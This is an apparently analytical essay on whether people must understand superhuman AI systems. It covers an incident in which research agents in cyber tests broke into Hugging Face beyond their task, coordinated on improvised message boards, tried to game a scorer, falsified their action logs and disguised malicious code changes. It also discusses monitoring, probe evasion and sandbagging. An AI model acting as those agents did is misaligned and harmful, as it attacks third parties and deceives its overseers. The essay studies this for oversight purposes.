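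This fits the definition of agency used here, because the agents pursued a goal for days and tried new approaches when old ones failed. It also tests whether people can understand such behaviour when the system is better than most of them at the task.

### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators could explain much of the behaviour because the agents had written down their reasoning. One agent noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

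Many of the tasks really were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of its programs, the intended flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

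OpenAI found this clue to what triggered the behaviour using only counts. But the clue doesn't show whether the trigger was the difficulty of the task or the time spent on it. An agent with an impossible task tends to work for longer, and OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer.

Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical report. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

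Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it through the intended flaw, so they treated the flag alone as worthless.

This makes the outside researchers' account more convincing, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. But the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these classifications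 in detail.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The scores alone would not have distinguished that agent from one that had solved its task. This is a problem for the reliability argument, which relies on records such as test scores. A defender could answer that the scoring was at fault, and that a log of each agent's actions would have exposed the cheating without any account of the agent's reasons.

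Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, and wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective", so self-interest does not explain everything they did. OpenAI suspects that its training caused this. It had trained models to work together through a special tool, and believes they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was unavailable. When it reviewed the written reasoning from one training run, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. This helps explain how training produced the behaviour, but a trend in one run does not establish the cause. The outside researchers could not test the idea because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

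People already have the concepts needed to understand this behaviour, such as cheating on a test, helping colleagues and carrying on because everyone else is doing it. The incident is therefore evidence against the idea that agency becomes unintelligible as soon as a system is very good at a difficult task. It is weaker evidence about future systems, which may write down less of what drives them. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be why the agents seemed unconcerned about who might read it.

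Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, so investigators could not assume that every transcript was accurate. A search for attempts to manipulate the written reasoning itself found none. Most of the deception agents wrote about targeted automated checks. The researchers found little reasoning about hiding from people, and the clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes in Hugging Face's files.

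### Too much evidence to read

Each motive was easy to state, but nobody could have read all the evidence for it. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 238 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours to read them all, or 34 years of full-time work.

Many of the messages were also hard to follow. One agent's task was impossible because no other part of the program used the flawed code's output, and its request for help included the words "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Wijk and colleagues remained unsure what some passages meant. This looks like a mild case of the interactional opacity that Horvitz and West warn about, since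 the words were still English but the context needed to understand them was available mainly to the agents.

The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents used about $400,000 of computing credit and wrote over a thousand pages. They overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. When one of them described how an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

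Durán and Jongsma's objection to opaque explainers applies here. The researchers checked samples by hand where they could, and they say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. They also think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI assistance.

### Whether anyone looked inside the model

Henry argues that nobody read the research model's internal states during the incident, "as far as the reports say". The two reports support him. Wijk and colleagues name the transcripts and the message board as their main sources, and OpenAI describes reviewing written reasoning, actions and outputs. Henry also searched both reports for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. This shows what the published conclusions are based on, but it does not prove that nobody at OpenAI tried to read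 the internal states, especially as the company withheld some details.

The outside researchers could not try interpretability tools on the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The tools might not have worked anyway. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

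It is unclear how much white-box evidence would have added. The agents had already written that they were going beyond their task, so no probe was needed to detect this. A probe might have helped to settle whether the scorer or the solutions mattered more to them, or revealed a motive they never wrote down.

Henry makes a better case for using probes as a second source of evidence. Agents that expect someone to read their records can try to shape what they write, but a probe does not depend on those records. He concedes that he has not shown that probes work against agents that know about them. He also cites Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

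### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system looks for signs of deception, cheating and other misbehaviour in models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI had monitoring of this kind in July, but had concentrated it on the models its staff used for coding, not on research tests.

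The claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But it is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, which it expanded after studying this incident. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which would affect how seriously staff took each alert. It now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so in effect suspicious work may continue only if someone can explain it quickly.

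Earlier warnings had not been enough to prevent the attack:

- Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the server had failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and blocked the weakness, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

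Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. In June, staff knew roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board's existence or significance in early July. So staff had a partly correct explanation, but it did not reach the right people or lead anyone to stop the tests. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. An alert on July 19 led staff to agents operating in OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion only on July 20.

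Hugging Face knew less about the agents but still cut off their access on July 13. When it disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records. Sceptics of explainability could fairly point out that defenders can block an intruder without knowing its motives, though the attack was already winding down by the time Hugging Face cut off access. Many agents had stopped running early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

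Sceptics could also cite a later OpenAI experiment. The company built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task, and tried the model with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial coding product. In preliminary results, the rate could drop to less than 1% of its previous level without anyone having to explain the model's internals. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model might behave better if it recognised the test.

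### Code that people diagnose only when they need to

Software engineers face a milder version of this problem because AI tools write code faster than people can read it. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners about how their teams keep control. One said that AI-written code typically takes three to four times as long to review as to generate.

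Another, a senior engineer at a digital agency, no longer aimed to understand every line, but wanted systems that people can diagnose and reconstruct on demand, using logs, diagrams and other tools. Stolze and Strässle call this *operational explainability*. Automated tests and rules catch many routine faults, which leaves people to judge whether the overall design makes sense.

The other interviews show why engineers still see a need to read code closely. A software architect said that a short-lived prototype may not need any line-by-line understanding, but that changing the structure of a database requires someone to understand every statement. An engineering manager could not change parts of a system because he could no longer trace why they were there. A third participant described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Such code passes its tests but causes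 trouble when someone has to modify it.

Five interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or whether they work. Stolze and Strässle also surveyed 50 computer science graduates from their institution's alumni network. Of these, 43 named code quality as a risk of AI-assisted development and 40 named long-term maintainability. The study cites an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily other developers could build on AI-assisted code, so the worry about maintainability may be exaggerated, at least for some kinds of work.

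These engineers want to understand the code, not the AI system that wrote it, much as pharmacologists can study a molecule without knowing why a system proposed it. Code is also unusually easy to investigate, because people can run it, change it and test its parts separately. The Hugging Face incident shows a limit of diagnosis on demand. Investigators could reconstruct most of what happened from OpenAI's records, but this took weeks, whereas the attack took a few days. Diagnosing problems afterwards works best when people can undo the damage.

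### Incidents that nobody sees

The July attack was discovered because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI's security tools detected unusual activity. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and most of that activity attracted much less attention. Incidents that set off no alarm are unlikely to be investigated. The ones that are investigated are probably more conspicuous and easier to understand than the rest, so published incidents may make AI misbehaviour look more intelligible than it is.

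The same bias can affect the search within an incident. The researchers had an AI model search the transcripts for deception, which worked best when agents wrote about what they were doing. An agent that misled people without mentioning it would have been harder to find. The fact that the search found little reasoning about deceiving humans is therefore only weak evidence that agents rarely deceived them.

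Outside investigators also depend on the developer for their evidence. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published account. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the researchers pointed out that their data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a set covering a little over 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the researchers could not have obtained the transcripts without its cooperation. They say OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some of their judgement calls.

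Their agreement did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine this, trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and check whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint in a lecture on November 10, 2026. According to Henry, Christiano said that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside AI companies, so the public relies on a few outsiders to review it. He also said that as systems become superhuman, "we can no longer understand how these systems think". Investigators of such a system might still have logs of its actions, as Hugging Face did in July, but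 no readable reasoning to help interpret them.

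## Cases of superhuman results that people used, checked or learned from

Chess players have long taken advice from engines, programs that rate every position and suggest the best next moves without giving any readable reasoning. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI in science, notes that engine ratings now appear on livestreams of major games, and that players study engines so closely that the top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation. Engines still often play moves that these grandmasters can't fully explain. The World Computer Chess Championship held its last event in October 2024 because its organisers thought that making engines stronger "has no real research value".

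### Why players accept moves they cannot follow

A player who doubts an engine's suggestion can play the position out against that engine or another one. The rules are fixed and everyone can see who won. If the advice is bad, the player loses a game. The engine is also designed to find strong moves, and misleading the player wouldn't help it do that.

A famous example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol. In their second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised both Lee and the commentators. Nobody could tell from the move alone whether it was brilliant or a blunder. AlphaGo won the game, which was some evidence that the move was good, but a single win can't show how much one move contributed.

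For a while, people could still improve the play of chess computers. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs using three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. According to the essay, that ended in 2017, when AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and a human partner "added nothing". By then, a person who overruled the program was more likely to make its play worse than better.

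A program with a superhuman record may still play badly in some positions. Research from 2022 suggests that small, deliberately chosen changes to a position can mislead programs like AlphaZero. Such a weakness might never show up in ordinary games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in its internal states (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

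They represented each concept as a list of weights $v$ on AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had rejected, and solved this problem:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is those at the same step of a rejected one. The concept must be at least as strong at each step of the line AlphaZero chose as at the same step of the rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the total size of the weights, leaves most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

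This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways:

- They used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably require something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
- They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, then checked whether it made better choices in new positions. The filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates.
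- They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Applying both percentages would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn.

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's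 move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be at least eight rises about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, the standard error based on their published counts seems to be at least 0.32, so the gain is probably less certain than they suggest. They call the study only a proof of concept.

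The grandmasters may also simply have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They addressed a similar problem with the weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions for comparison, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the line. The grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

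Schut and colleagues could explain the individual moves, but not exactly what the puzzles had in common. They warn that their description of the concept may not fully capture it. If the grandmaster did learn it, people can learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. This is encouraging for human understanding, but an overseer who has to justify a decision to someone else would still need a verbal explanation.

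### What a Lean proof establishes

An error in a long proof can go unnoticed for years, unlike bad moves in a game, which eventually lead to losses. Mathematicians can now avoid this by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even if the force acting on it is smooth and its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

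A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The checker confirms that the statement follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms. *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics. Nobody needs to read the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged on the way to the proof, either. Even if the agents were confused or dishonest, the proof would stand as long as the checker has no bugs and the file adds no assumptions. As with interactive proofs, a weak checker can be enough to verify the work of a very capable prover.

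The check does not show that the formal statement is the one people meant. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, wrote that formal verification does not answer the question "did I write down the right thing?" For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who copied a textbook formula without noticing this could prove a statement that differs from the one in the book.

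The Navier–Stokes result raises this question even though OpenAI addressed the official wording. The Clay Institute's version allows an outside force, and the proof depends on it. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts omit this force when they state the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. It is unclear whether anyone can extend the proof to the version without the force, so some mathematicians may feel that the system found a loophole. Lean cannot settle that, but a mathematician can read the statement and its definitions to judge whether the right statement has a proof, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

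A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the argument. In August, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to prove a related result about fluids without friction. Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster said the models' English explanation was barely readable. He and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, began going through each step to write a version other researchers could follow.

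On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge had worked on it with Anthropic's AI for about six weeks. Alpöge supplied the original strategy, and the AI later contributed several surprising and crucial steps. Several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, which checks formal proofs, confirmed that the proof is correct.

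Mathematicians disagree about the value of proofs that a computer has checked but no person has read in full, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The value seems to depend on what they want from a proof. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a checked proof of it would establish those results even if nobody understood the proof. But a mathematician who hopes to learn a new method from the proof has to understand it.

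### The results that people still have to check

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model to which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

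About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 216 main results had no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and 14 others needed revision. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only manuscripts with known problems. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

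If writing the Lean versions exposed few mistakes, mathematicians would have more reason to trust the other results. However, the proofs that are hardest to write in Lean may also be the most likely to be wrong.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of human review, and that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. Even when a proof has a Lean version, reviewers still have to decide whether the result is new or important.

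OpenAI also announced in October that it had solved the Clay Institute's problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that the Nobel-winning physicist David Gross recruited four other leading specialists to examine the 1,147-page text. That is sensible for one extraordinary claim, but there aren't enough such specialists to check hundreds of manuscripts this way.

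### Metformin and breast screening

Doctors judge treatments by what happens to patients, because medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors can measure whether a patient's blood sugar falls, and trials can compare patients who take the drug with those who don't. London uses such drugs to argue that medicine can accept reliable treatments without a theory of how they work.

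Metformin also has a long history, which Asimov Press traces through herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. An AI-designed drug could go through the same kinds of trial, but it would start without decades of experience in patients. Even if an AI system proposed a hundred drugs in a day, researchers would still have to wait years to learn the long-term effects of each.

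Doctors can use outcomes to check a medical AI system in much the same way. In the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, when either the AI system or a radiologist flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the patient back for further tests. If they called her back, the tests could show whether she had cancer, so doctors could check whether the system was right without knowing why it had flagged her scan.

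The same check works less well when the system finds nothing. If the radiologist also clears the scan, the patient has no further tests, and a missed cancer may be found only at her next screening or when she develops symptoms. A hospital can identify false alarms within weeks, but it has to follow patients for much longer to count the missed cancers. The radiologist catches some of the cancers the system misses sooner, but fewer if the system is much better than the radiologist at reading scans.

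### Discoveries that nobody can use

The Asimov Press essay warns that people may not understand what a neural network discovers, which is a different problem from whether they can see how the network works. AI scientists have no inherent reason to use human categories, and if they work mainly with one another, they may develop their own conventions. Valuable discoveries could then be "effectively stranded" in a mass of output that no institution can interpret or use.

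The author compares this to past scientific revolutions, in which researchers had to adopt new basic concepts. Those changes took generations, but AI could bring about similar changes in years or months. Chess is a limited guide because an engine cannot change how the pieces move, while a very capable scientific system might change the concepts scientists use to describe the world.

The essay goes too far in claiming that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, at least if interpreting a discovery means knowing why it works. Its own example of metformin shows that people can use a drug without fully understanding its mechanism, though they do have to know what the substance is, how to make it, how much to give and what to measure. Similarly, mathematicians can use a theorem with an unreadable proof if they understand the statement, but they could do little with a theorem whose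 statement relied on concepts nobody had learned.

The problem with OpenAI's manuscripts seems to be more one of quantity. People can recognise many of the questions they address, but need time to work out which answers are correct and important. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results.

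The essay proposes AI systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them. People would then need a reason to trust the explainer, as Durán and Jongsma argued about programs that explain black boxes. In mathematics, researchers could ask for each step of the explanation in Lean. In biology, they could use the explanation to predict the result of a new experiment. An explanation that made no new predictions would be harder to test.

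### Where a check can replace understanding

People could do without understanding in these cases largely because they had agreed on what success meant and could observe it without relying on the system's own claims. They could also expect most serious failures to become visible, though sometimes only after years. In addition, either the system had nothing to gain by deceiving them or, as with Lean, its motives did not affect the result of the check.

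These conditions are much harder to meet when the concern is deception. Players can notice a chess engine's bad advice because they lose games, but overseers who have been successfully deceived remain satisfied with the system. There is also no agreed test of whether a system is misleading people. Even with Lean, a dishonest system could prove a slightly different theorem and describe it as the one people asked for, so someone has to read the formal statement.

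An AI agent's behaviour is easier to check when people can name the actions they want to forbid. For example, reliable network records can show whether an agent contacted an outside computer. There is no comparable test of what the agent is ultimately pursuing, and a correct result does not show it either. The Navier–Stokes proof is valid however the 10,000 agents behaved, so it reveals little about their behaviour. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout, but outsiders cannot check this as they can check the proof.

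Manipulation could look like successful teaching. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, which was reasonable because AlphaZero is clearly stronger at chess than any human and people can play the positions out. But suppose an AI system taught drug regulators to judge risks, and experimenters scored them by how often they agreed with it. Their scores would rise whether the system had taught them something true or manipulated them into accepting a false view of the risks.

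## Documents and surveys on who makes explanation a condition

No rule stops chess players and mathematicians from using results they don't understand. Companies face more constraints when they let AI systems make decisions about people, or when they release very capable models. Some of these constraints are laws, and others are policies that AI developers have written for themselves.

Laws and policies call for explanations of different things. A lender may have to tell a customer why it turned her down, and a developer may have to tell a regulator why it considers a new model safe enough to release. Both could probably do this without knowing in detail how the model works internally.

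### A refused phone contract

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to making explanation a condition of using an AI system. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

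The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, describes how the case began. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

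The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a plausible account that doesn't match what the system did is not enough. If the company later showed her a different assessment from the one that lost her the contract, it has to explain the difference as well.

The explanation also has to be short and clear. The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check them for consistency. The Court of Justice decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

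Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not make this impossible, because the Court did not ask for complete faithfulness. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. The bank in the earlier example could tell the mortgage applicant this without any insight into its network.

This kind of answer still leaves the company a lot of choice. If a score uses ten facts about a person, and each could have had two other values, her data could have been different in 59,048 ways. The company might tell her that a longer time at her current address would have been enough, without mentioning that a different postcode would have been too. Both statements could be true, but the one about the postcode is more likely to make her suspect discrimination.

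The Court added that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain. A lender that cannot give even this modest explanation therefore apparently breaks the law if it leaves such decisions to its system, however accurate the system is. This is an exception to the reliability argument. The Court's reason is procedural, like Vredenburgh's, because it is that people cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand.

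Companies also cannot withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. They must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court found that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a system makes about a person on its own. It may not apply if an employee uses the system's advice but really makes the decision.

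### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has further rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education, law enforcement or access to essential services (listed in Annex III). Others are high-risk because they belong to products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and lifts (listed in Annex I). The Act calls the company that develops a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

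The European Commission's official online text of *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and what risks they foresee. But they have to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". The wording seems to allow a provider to meet much of this duty with test results, which would suit defenders of the reliability argument. It also seems to allow regulators to decide that nobody can interpret some outputs appropriately without an explanation.

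Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee a running system to understand its relevant abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A recruiter who knew that a system was 85% accurate and often misjudged people with career breaks could do all of this without knowing why it misjudged them.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system. Hiring is on the Act's list, so recruiters like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment would count as overseers. The recruiters with the better system appeared to check less, and it is unclear whether a warning would have changed that. The EU has relaxed a related duty. Companies used to have to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support the development of that knowledge.

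When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. So lawmakers chose an extra check rather than a fuller explanation for one of the most sensitive uses of AI. This works partly because people can compare two faces themselves.

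Article 86 is the part of the Act most like the GDPR right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

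This right can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The patient whom the health service turned down in the earlier example could probably use it. She would learn how the service used the system's output, but not necessarily how the system produced it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Whether the "main elements" will be enough for that depends on how courts interpret the phrase.

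### When the duties begin

In 2026, the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes this partly to delays in the technical standards and official guidance that companies need in order to comply. The table shows when each duty begins.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they explain | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
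| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation to the person affected | How it used the person's data to reach an automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | How to interpret and use the output | December 2027 for Annex III, August 2028 for Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to human overseers | Abilities, limits and output | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, though perhaps with little effect yet |
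| AI Act, Article 75a | Company to the EU's AI Office | Its AI system, on request | Summer 2026 |

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is not entirely clear. *Article 86*, on the online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it as 2 August 2026, which fits the amended Act because the postponement covers a different chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

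Systems already in use may also remain exempt from the Act for longer. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply. A public health service might therefore tell a patient who asks for an explanation now that her right exists but doesn't yet cover the system it used, though a court could disagree.

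Article 75a lets the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI models, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. This power covers only systems the Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Companies that disobey can be fined. The article does not define what an explanation must contain, and a company can hardly tell the Office more than its own engineers know. The Office can use the power to investigate, but companies do not need its approval of an explanation before they release a system.

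### What stops a developer from releasing a model

None of these provisions requires developers to explain a model's internal computation before release. Companies also follow their own policies for their most capable models. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document describing how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but said that its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

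The 2025 version of that framework sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of a dangerous ability such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level. Staff can apply both rules without knowing how the model works, by testing what it can do and judging whether the safeguards would hold.

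Other developers' policies are similar. An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and release if their protective measures were not good enough. The companies' tests were meant to bring out a model's full abilities, which is difficult if the model can hide some of them, as in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

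Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to requiring an explanation. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. But this case explains the company's safety measures, and the evidence for it could come from interpretability, tests and monitoring.

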